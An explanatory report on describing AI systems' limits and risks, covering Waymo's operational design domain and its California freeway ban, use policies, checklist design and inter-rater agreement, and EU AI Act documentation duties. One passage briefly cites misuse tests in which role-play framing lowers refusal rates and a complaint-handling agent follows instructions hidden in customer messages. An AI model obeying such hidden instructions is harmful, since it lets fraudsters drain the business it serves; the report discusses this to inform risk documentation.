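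According to the York guidance, developers who set a domain also have to show that the vehicle drives safely inside it, detects when its conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place.

California has written similar demands into its rules for driverless cars. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, dates the current version to April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (the DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles), a manufacturer has to:

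- identify the domain, and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it
- list common conditions in which the vehicles cannot operate at all or cannot operate reliably
- describe what a vehicle does when it meets such a condition or leaves the domain

Widening a domain is deliberately harder than narrowing it. Before a company can add a type of road, enter a new area or remove a listed condition, it needs the DMV's approval and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 miles of testing. The DMV can narrow the domain immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

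Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the robotaxi company submitted in August, is an example of a completed description:

| Field | Waymo's entry |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and others, plus parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
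| Time | Day and night |
| Area | As shown on a map |
| Adjustable limits | Waymo may restrict its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather |

CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported in November 2025 that the DMV had extended the map to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Within that area, the only fixed exclusion is snow and ice. The statement does not mention construction zones.

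### How California narrowed Waymo's domain

Construction zones had already caused trouble. In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into closed sections of freeway, and the company paused its freeway rides. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars began to return to freeways in late July.

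On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because it found that they posed an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars kept running on city streets.

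Waymo can keep its cars off freeways without relying on the ability that failed, because freeways are on the map. If the DMV had barred the cars only from construction zones, a much narrower limit, a car that didn't recognise a closure couldn't have recognised that it had reached the edge of its domain. For other systems too, if the system or its user can't detect the true boundary, developers should probably set a wider limit that the system or user can detect.

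The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway operations although, as Waymo pointed out, the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The department based its decision on the danger to construction workers, who had no say in whether the cars came near them. It had already tried a milder response. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a spokesperson said the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions from May.

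Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that is an average over all its driverless miles, and it can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. The lower average does mean that the ban may lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers. A temporary limit with a clear condition for lifting it limits that harm. The DMV will lift this ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which according to Potter means showing that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

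### Systems without a fixed use

A maker can write an operational design domain only if it can list the conditions of use. The developers of a general-purpose language model can't do that, because people use it for homework, contracts, medical questions and much else. Many developers instead publish an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. A driverless car may operate only within its stated domain, but users of a language model may do anything the policy does not forbid, even if nobody has tested that use.

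Developers may prohibit a use because the model does it badly or because it does it too well. A ban on diagnosing patients may reflect unreliable answers, which makes it a limitation. A ban on writing fraudulent emails concerns a task at which the model may excel, so the underlying harm belongs under risks. A description should give the reason for each ban, and it should separate uses that the developers have tested from those they have not. For a model that summarises contracts, among many other things, it could look like this:

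| Status | Example | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Summarising English leases of up to 40 pages; the model left out an important clause in 12 of 300 | Decide whether an error rate of 4% is acceptable |
| Untested | Summarising Polish leases, and anything else not listed as tested | Test it before relying on it |
| Prohibited because unreliable | Deciding whether to sign a lease without a lawyer | Use another method |
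| Prohibited because harmful | Writing a lease that deceives tenants | Do not do it, with this model or any other |

The second row solves much of the problem of listing uses for a system that has endless possible ones. Developers need to list only the uses they have tested, and any use not listed counts as untested.

Use policies are weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but the researchers counted only 21.2% as having a use policy. That count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba has a policy but does not mention it in the model cards or licences. Including Qwen would raise the figure to 40.4%, although users can easily miss a policy that the card doesn't mention.

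Even a visible use policy may have little force. Many developers release their models under standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow use for any purpose. A separate policy that forbids some purposes conflicts with the licence, and Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often prevails. Developers also have few ways to find out what people do with a downloaded copy. They should therefore hesitate to list a use policy as a way of reducing risk unless they can name something that enforces it.

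### Does safety belong to the model or to the use?

Some people doubt that a description of a model can state its risks at all, because they think safety depends on the use and only the deployer can assess it. Suppose a speech-recognition model makes more mistakes with certain accents. The mistakes are a nuisance if a student uses it to take notes, but if an official uses it to transcribe asylum interviews, someone could lose the right to stay in the country. The people at risk, the severity and the available safeguards all differ between the two uses. A harmful request can also look exactly like a harmless one. The IT department and a thief might both ask a model to draft an email telling staff to reset their passwords, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two requests. Rao and colleagues partly agree, arguing that some risks, including those that arise from how people interact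 with a system, become visible only when someone considers a particular use.

Some dangerous capabilities exist before anyone decides how to use a model. Rao and colleagues compare two image generators, one trained on pornographic or violent pictures and the other only on safe ones. The first is more likely to produce abusive images if someone misuses it, and its developers know this before they have any customers. Similarly, if a model can give working instructions for a biological weapon, its developers can find that out and report it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters that a careful deployer would add.

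The reply seems right about capabilities, and the first argument seems right about likelihood and severity. The developers can describe what the model can do, and the deployer can add who might be harmed in its setting and how badly. This only works if the developers state their test conditions. Chae and colleagues want model cards to cover realistic attempts at misuse, such as hiding a request in a role-play or building up to it over several messages. For example, a model might refuse 97 of 100 direct requests for dangerous instructions but only 70 of 100 when the user presents them as part of a story. A card that gave only the first figure would mislead a deployer whose product lets people write fiction.

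The online shop whose agent handles complaints needs both kinds of information. The model's developers might report that the model followed instructions hidden in a message in 3 of 200 tests. Only the shop knows that its agent can refund up to $50 without approval. One successful attack would therefore cost at most $50, but a fraudster who sent thousands of complaints could take much more.

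## How are such checklists built and tested?

Many good ideas about documenting AI could easily become checklist items, such as a risk entry with six parts or the rule that a user must be able to check each limit, so designers have to decide which to keep. Most follow roughly the same steps, but they differ a lot in whom they consult and how much they test the result.

### From a long list to a short form

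Designers begin by collecting candidate items from research papers, interviews, laws and accident reports. Each kind of source has gaps. For example, interviewees mention only what comes to mind during the interview, and accident reports cover only harms that have already happened.

Next, the designers group the candidate items and cut some of them. For example, a bank with 80 candidates for a form on its loan system could merge "Is it accurate?", "What is the error rate?" and "How often does it refuse good customers?" into one item on how often the system wrongly approves or refuses people. Cutting items is useful because people tend to fill in long forms carelessly, but it is hard because almost every item has a supporter.

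Each remaining item then needs to be worded so that an assessor can answer it. "Is the system fair and well documented?" combines two questions, and assessors could disagree about both. They can answer "Does the document give error rates for each age group?" in a minute. But with this narrower wording, the bank could report errors by age and leave out sex.

Even published checklists can have confusing wording. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for evaluating the explanations that clinical software gives. The instruction for its "domain relevance" item is to report on actionability, which is the name of a different item. Another item is called "reasonableness" in the list and "coherence" in the accompanying text. Two careful assessors could therefore rate different things under the same item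 number.

Trying the form on real systems should reveal such problems, especially if the people who fill it in did not write it. The designers then revise the form and try it on new systems, because reusing the old ones wouldn't show whether it works in general or only on the systems they revised it for. For the same reason, developers test a model on data they didn't use to train it.

### Who decides what goes in

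Winikoff and colleagues developed their scoresheet largely on their own, repeatedly applying and revising it. A small team can work quickly and keep a form short and consistent. But its members can include only what they have read or noticed, and they may not realize that others find an item unclear.

Co-design involves the people who will use the checklist. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about how their teams dealt with fairness. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a list from existing checklists and research. The draft covered six stages of a product's life, with six to fourteen items for each.

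They then held 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be particularly easy or hard to carry out. After the first round, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of teams using it well or badly for participants to discuss in the second round.

Practitioners wanted the list to follow the stages of their work, with checks at moments when they already pause, whereas many existing lists follow ethical principles. Participants also asked for templates and worked examples, much as the World Health Organization supplements its short surgical checklist with a larger packet of guidance. They warned that it would be hard to consult affected groups or to monitor fairness after launch, but the researchers included both in the list. All 48 participants worked in the industry, so the people affected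 by the industry's products had no direct say in the checklist.

Even a co-designed list may not suit every team. Participants expected to adapt it to their own products, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, later examined how practitioners do this. Adaptation makes a list more useful to each team but the completed forms harder to compare.

A third approach, the Delphi method, is to consult a panel of experts in several rounds. The organisers send out the candidate items, and each expert rates them anonymously. The experts then see a summary of the ratings and can revise their own. The organisers might keep any item that at least 80% of the panel considers essential. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, but an 80% rule can remove an item that matters greatly to a minority, such as the only two of 20 panellists who know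 what it is like to be refused a loan.

Brankovic and colleagues based CLIX-M on a qualitative study and a literature search. When they published it, they had not yet carried out the Delphi process they planned with universities, companies, regulators and clinicians. The checklist's items cover the purpose of the explanations, their value to clinicians, and technical qualities such as correctness and consistency. Clinicians rate some items on four-point scales. For example, a long hospital stay may signal that a patient is likely to get worse, but an explanation that cites it would score badly on actionability because a doctor can't change how long the patient has already been there.

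### IEEE 7001

Standards organisations use working groups, whose members have to agree on a text that others can apply. In 2021, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7001, its transparency standard for autonomous systems, which covers software as well as robots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the group's main disagreements. Members debated, for example, whether a plain log of events is transparent enough or whether the system should also interpret the log, which could introduce errors.

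The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. This definition excludes false or deceptive information, which is an advantage over the Global Explanation Checklist, which has no item on whether a description is true.

Instead of one score, a system receives separate levels, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five stakeholder groups:

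- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
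| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already offered and deliberately made the higher levels demanding. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models can now fluently answer the questions at both levels, so the main difficulty is making sure the answers are true.

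The levels are cumulative for investigators, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3, but they are not cumulative for users. A robot that can answer "why?" but has no manual would reach user level 3 without offering any global explanation. An assessment therefore has to list every level a system meets for its users.

#### A toy and a vacuum cleaner

Developers can use the levels to assess an existing system or to specify what a new one must provide. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both uses with invented products. They assess RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear that talks to children and has cameras for eyes, and write a specification for a robot vacuum cleaner that its maker wants to sell to hospitals and care homes.

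| Group | RoboTED: levels met | Vacuum cleaner: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents, which covers risks such as addiction to the toy, and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive guide |
| Public | 1: it announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, and the public can find out what data it stores |
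| Certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: similar evidence, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2: a log of inputs, commands and movements | 3: the log also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: also quality management, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

If RoboTED frightened a child, investigators could use its log to find out what the bear had heard and how it had moved, but the log would not necessarily show what it had decided to do. An earlier risk assessment had recommended the log, and Winfield and colleagues assumed that the bear's maker had followed that advice.

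The vacuum cleaner's specification also explains why some higher levels are unnecessary. Users do not need answers to "why?" because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators do not need recorded reasons, partly because the robot does not learn. Other forms could also include reasons for omissions, since a blank box on the Global Explanation Checklist may mean either that the developer forgot the item or that nobody needed it.

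A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for even one group. RoboTED, for example, would comply just by announcing that it is a robot. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant" and want developers to report the level for every group.

#### What changed in the final version

The final standard fills the gap at the top of the users' scale with level 5, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation. They describe level 1 as general information about how the system works, including any data it uses. The draft's shortened table mentions only a manual, a difference that may come partly from the shortening. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the fifth group more broadly, as expert advisers in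 litigation or administrative actions. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and provides it for free.

### Tick boxes, levels and scores

Tick boxes are quick to fill in and easy to compare across systems, but levels show more about quality, as long as each level is better than the one below. For a blind user, an interactive visualisation at level 2 might be worse than a plain manual at level 1.

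A single level can also combine several requirements. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5. A system reaches level 5 only if it can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group. A system that explained everything to engineers but nothing to its users would not reach level 5, and readers could not tell why from its score alone.

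The Explanation Scorecard reduces the result to one number from 1 to 7. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, designed it to rate how well an explanation helps people work out for themselves how an AI system behaves. For the bank's loan system, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the explanation offers | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features the system considered | "Income and existing debts" |
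| 2 | Examples of success | Three borrowers whom it approved and who repaid |
| 3 | Examples of failure | Two borrowers whom it approved and who did not repay |
| 4 | The system's reasoning | The rule that combines income and debts |
| 5 | The reasons for its failures | The rule ignores debts to family members |
| 6 | A way to explore changes | The clerk changes the income and sees the new result |
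| 7 | Adaptation in both directions | The clerk corrects the system, which improves its model or explanations |

A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips the levels below. If the bank's software let clerks change an applicant's income but never showed them a mistake, it would still get a 6. A system that described its failures but gave clerks no way to explore them would get a 5, though it might well be more useful to a clerk who needs to know when to distrust it.

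The numbers only rank the answers, so a 6 is not twice as good as a 3, and an average of several scores would mean little. Brankovic and colleagues also advise against adding up the clinical ratings in CLIX-M. An explanation that is highly relevant but impossible to act on should not get the same total as one that is moderately relevant and moderately actionable.

Written answers avoid most of these losses but take longer to write and are hard to compare. A reasonable compromise is a tick or a level with a sentence of evidence beside it, as in the assessment of RoboTED. A reader who doubts the rating can then check the evidence.

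### Does the form cover what matters?

Designers can test a checklist's coverage by collecting things that people needed to know and counting how many the form would have captured. In the IBM interviews, for example, 73% of the users' questions fitted the question bank's categories. Designers could also take 50 past failures of AI systems and judge whether an honestly completed form would have warned anyone.

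Comparing two forms on the same case takes less work. The IEEE 7001 standard gives the example of a medical diagnosis system whose users need an interactive description and answers to "why?" and "what if?". Winikoff and colleagues point out that their scoresheet would also record whether the explanations reflect the system's real reasons and how confident the system is. IEEE 7001 covers matters that the scoresheet leaves out, such as warning bystanders that sensors are collecting information. The comparison shows that neither form is complete, but it doesn't show whether both leave out something important.

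### Do two assessors agree?

If two people fill in the same form for the same system and get different results, the result depends partly on who did the assessment. Suppose assessors A and B independently answer 50 yes-or-no items about the bank's system:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| A says no | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 items, or 76%. This sounds good, but both say "yes" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered without reading the document. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

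kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each assessor says "yes" to 36 of 50 items, or 72%, and "no" to 28%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8% of items and "no" to 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 59.7%, and

kappa = (0.76 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These assessors got only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The designers should find out whether the 12 disputed items were worded unclearly or the assessors had different readers in mind.

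Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If both assessors said "yes" to 46 of 50 items and disagreed on the other four, with each saying "yes" to two, they would agree on 92% of the items, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The designers should therefore publish the whole table of answers and include some poor documents in the test so that "no" is sometimes the right answer.

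Hoffman and colleagues measured agreement between researchers using the Explanation Scorecard. They began with 165 articles and kept 33, which described 34 systems with real machine-generated explanations. Two researchers scored the systems separately and agreed on only about half. After discussion, they agreed on 70%. A third researcher then scored the systems, and the team clarified several of the scorecard's levels. Agreement between pairs of researchers rose to 70–87%, then reached 100% after a final discussion.

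The article gives no kappa, but its published scores allow a rough estimate. If each researcher had assigned each level as often as it appears in the final scores, they would have agreed on about 24% of systems by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.34 for the first round and about 0.6 to 0.8 for the later range.

The first agreement figure best indicates how new assessors would use the original form. The later figures show that people can reach agreement by talking, but the researchers were also rewriting the levels to fit the same 34 systems. A fairer test would have new assessors apply the final version to new systems.

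Full agreement also does not guarantee consistent scores. Two of the image systems have almost the same description. In both, the user marks which of the retrieved images belong to a category, which the article classifies as training the AI. Yet one system received a 6 and the other a 7. The systems may differ in a way that the descriptions leave out. The article's conclusion also gives the number of reports at the two highest levels as 11, but the individual scores put 13 there.

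The publications that introduced these instruments report the following tests:

| Instrument | Trial | Agreement between assessors | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Explanation Checklist and XAI scoresheet | Authors applied the scoresheet to six systems | Not reported | Not tested |
| IEEE 7001 (draft) | Two invented products | Not reported | Not tested |
| Fairness checklist | Comments from 38 workshop participants | Not reported | Not tested; pilot studies planned |
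| CLIX-M | Invented examples | Not reported | Not tested; field trials planned |
| Explanation Scorecard | 34 published systems | About 50% at first, later 70–87% | Not tested |

Researchers have begun to use CLIX-M. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood-sugar prediction for people with diabetes, reports that its evaluation follows CLIX-M. But it lists CLIX-M's principles as transparency, clinical relevance and reproducibility, which are not the checklist's own categories. This suggests that researchers can adopt a checklist before they agree on what it means. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* still describes CLIX-M as needing validation in clinical settings.

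### Do checklists change results? Evidence from surgery

Even if a form covers the right things and assessors agree on the answers, it may make no difference. To test this, the bank could randomly give half its clerks a document that passes the checklist and the other half the old document, then compare their decisions on the same applications. No such trial appears in the publications on these five instruments, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

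The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has 19 items that surgical teams go through together. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported the results of introducing it in eight hospitals. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

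The Canadian province of Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 procedures in each period. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the risk-adjusted death rate was 0.71% before adoption and did not differ significantly afterwards. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, which was not a significant change either.

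The Ontario study was large enough to detect an improvement like the one in 2009. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion, the death rate would have dropped by about 0.33 percentage points, to about 0.38%. Chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 0.07 percentage points between groups of this size, though the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

There are several possible explanations for the different results:

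- Teams may not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* carries remarks by Lucian Leape of Harvard, who doubted these reports in an editorial published with the study.
- Three months may have been too short. In an earlier programme against catheter infections, which The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days, but researchers measured the lower figure after 16 to 18 months.
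- Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the 2009 study, so there was less room for improvement.
- The checklist may not have caused all of the earlier improvement. Results improved in 2009 although teams did not complete every item, and some observers credited a change in hospital culture.

The two studies cannot show which explanation is right, because both compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without randomly choosing which hospitals would use it. But the Ontario results are probably better evidence of what happens when an authority promotes a form across a whole system, because the hospitals in the 2009 study had joined a research project and their staff may have been unusually motivated.

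### Box-ticking

Aviation gives a clearer picture of how people misuse checklists. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied how crews used them. Madaio and colleagues recount that pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check already covered them, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

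The practitioners in the fairness workshops feared something similar. One warned that an item on whether a team had "met this number of things" would be easy to game. Another recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly believed their software was secure. Managers also had an incentive to appear to have done the right thing. For these reasons, the fairness checklist has no thresholds and includes instructions for teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harm to different groups.

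Open items of this kind may lead to better discussions, but they make it harder for assessors to agree. Two people can easily check whether a document gives error rates by age, but they may never agree on whether a team has scrutinised its plans. Fixed items therefore suit a certifier who has to treat every developer alike, while open items suit a team still designing its system.

A form can include both kinds. The bank could require error rates for each age group and ask for the page where they appear. It could also have the developers meet the clerks before launch to discuss which applicants the tests left out, and record what they changed as a result. If these meetings never lead to changes, someone should check whether they have become a formality.

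## What does the law require a description to contain?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, probably has the most detailed legal requirements for describing AI systems. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the bank's loan system. Providers of high-risk systems must write two descriptions. Article 13 sets out what the instructions for deployers must contain, and Annex IV does the same for the technical documentation that authorities inspect. The bank built its own system, so it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

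### Which duties apply in December 2026?

No provider has to write either document yet. The rules for uses such as lending were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble explains that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The current dates are:

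| What providers have to produce | Start |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models, and a public summary of their training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Instructions and technical documentation for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and lending | December 2, 2027 |
| The same two documents for high-risk AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

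The high-risk rules exempt systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose one company sells its first loan system in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The first company can keep selling the same design for years without writing either document, while its competitor needs both from the first day. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but systems for private lenders and employers have no final deadline. The exemption saves companies from documenting old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the rules start and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the system.

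The European Commission can also limit several of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 11 and 13, for products where existing product law gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Two documents for two readers

The table compares the two lists, as they appear in the European Commission's *Article 13* and the European Commission's *Annex IV*, using the items of the Global Explanation Checklist:

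| Item | Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Technical documentation (Annex IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The hardware the system needs, and any mechanism for collecting logs | The architecture and how the software components fit together, versions, the user interface, connections to outside systems, and parts from other suppliers |
| Process | Human oversight, help with interpreting the output, and any changes planned in advance | The general logic of the system, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with reasons; also oversight and planned changes |
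| Performance | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them; results for particular groups "when appropriate" | Overall accuracy and accuracy for particular groups, why the measures suit the system, and signed and dated test reports |
| Risks | Circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk and discrimination, and the risk management system |
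| Limitations | Intended purpose and limitations of performance | Intended purpose and limitations of performance |
| Training data | Relevant information about the data "when appropriate" | Datasheets on where the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it |

Annex IV covers every item on the checklist, but Article 13 requires much less information about how the system works. A bank that bought a loan system would learn how accurate it is, but Article 13 does not expressly entitle the bank to know what type of model the system contains, or whether the lending rules apply before or after the model scores an applicant. The bank's risk managers would probably want this information, even if a clerk might not, and they would have to negotiate for it in the contract.

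The words "when appropriate" weaken two of the most useful parts of the instructions, the results for particular groups and the information about training data. In practice, the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate, so a company whose system did badly on borrowers under 25 could decide that figures by age were unnecessary. Annex IV does not attach this condition to accuracy by group, although it requires everything on its list only "as applicable" to the system. An authority might therefore see a poor result that the deployer never received.

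Unlike the Global Explanation Checklist, Article 13 requires the description to be true. Instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand them. A provider that covers every topic but gives a false error rate has not complied. The Act also covers topics that the checklist leaves out, such as the system's expected lifetime and maintenance. Annex IV requires a plan for monitoring the system after its release.

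Neither list mentions confidence intervals or a comparison with the method that the system replaces, so the bank could leave out both.

Neither document is written for the applicant whom the bank turns down. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes with a high-risk system. That explanation is local, though, and the bank can hardly give a sound one unless it understands the system. Most providers of Annex III systems will also have to enter their instructions in a public EU database. The applicant could look them up there, but the provider will have written them for a bank.

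### From a provision to a question

The Act states what a document must cover but rarely says how to tell whether it does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, tried to close this gap for recruitment software. Researchers in Pisa worked with software developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They first agreed on terms and a case, in which software reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist for human recruiters. They then turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of requirements, each with guiding questions. Finally, they looked for information that a provider would need but might be unable to get.

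An assessor could do something similar for the loan system. For example, three provisions of Article 13 might lead to these questions:

| Provision | Questions for the loan system | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | Does the document name the measure, the result and the loans in the test? Does it list changes, such as a recession, that could make the result worse? | Whether the list is complete |
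| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Are there figures by age, sex and region? If any are missing, does the document give a reason? | Whether the reason is a good one |
| Human oversight measures | Does the document state who reviews a flagged application, what that person sees and how to overrule the system? | Whether the reviewers have enough time to disagree with it |

Two assessors would probably agree on most of these answers. The question about missing figures is particularly useful because the provider has to defend its view of what is "appropriate" to answer it. But an assessor cannot check some legal requirements just by reading documents. To find out whether the instructions are comprehensible to deployers, somebody has to give deployers the instructions and check what they understood.

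Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult case, a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without further training. The company that builds the system must comply with the high-risk rules, but it may not know what data the model learned from or how the model's developers tested it. If the builder cannot document these things, the employer may struggle to oversee the system, and job applicants bear the consequences.

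Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this problem. A company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system has to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. The Digital Omnibus also clarified that when a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to supply documentation and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair to a company that never meant its chatbot to screen job applicants, but any supplier can avoid the duty in the same way.

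Like the designers of most of the checklists described above, Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of their toolkit to later work.

### Can an online checker do the work?

Small companies without lawyers may instead use one of the many websites that offer to work out their duties under the Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They searched as a software developer might, found 45 tools, and kept popular ones that were open to the public, made an actual assessment and used the final text of the Act. Eight of the 12 were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed technical material such as a model's test results or documentation. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires. Another tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

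The researchers invented six cases, one for each branch of the law:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has to meet transparency duties
- a provider of a general-purpose model
- a user of a spam filter, which carries minimal risk
- a developer of a model for research only, which is outside the Act

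They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

The checkers covered the rules on risk classes more consistently than the duties that follow from them. Coverage was weaker for data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. Many reports did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which have different duties. The reports also tended to use uncertain language and repeat the law instead of recommending specific steps. A report for a company that screens CVs, for example, might repeat that instructions have to be clear without suggesting who should write them or which test results to include.

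Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may give users a false sense of compliance. Their evidence is fairly good, since they published the reports for others to check. Two annotators coded the material and settled their differences by discussion, but the study doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand, so it is unclear how closely another team would agree with them about which advice is specific enough. The test may also overstate how well the tools work, because researchers who had studied the Act filled in the questionnaires. A small business might describe its own system wrongly, and the team found that tools lacked checks on what users enter.

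The law has also changed since the researchers selected the tools in September 2025. A checker that gave the right deadline for high-risk systems at that time would now give the wrong one unless its owner has updated it.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the 2025 date. The duties exist, according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, because companies that build on a model need to understand it well, both to integrate it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

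A provider has to prepare three descriptions:

| Description | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Tasks, architecture, design choices, training process and data, computing power and energy use |
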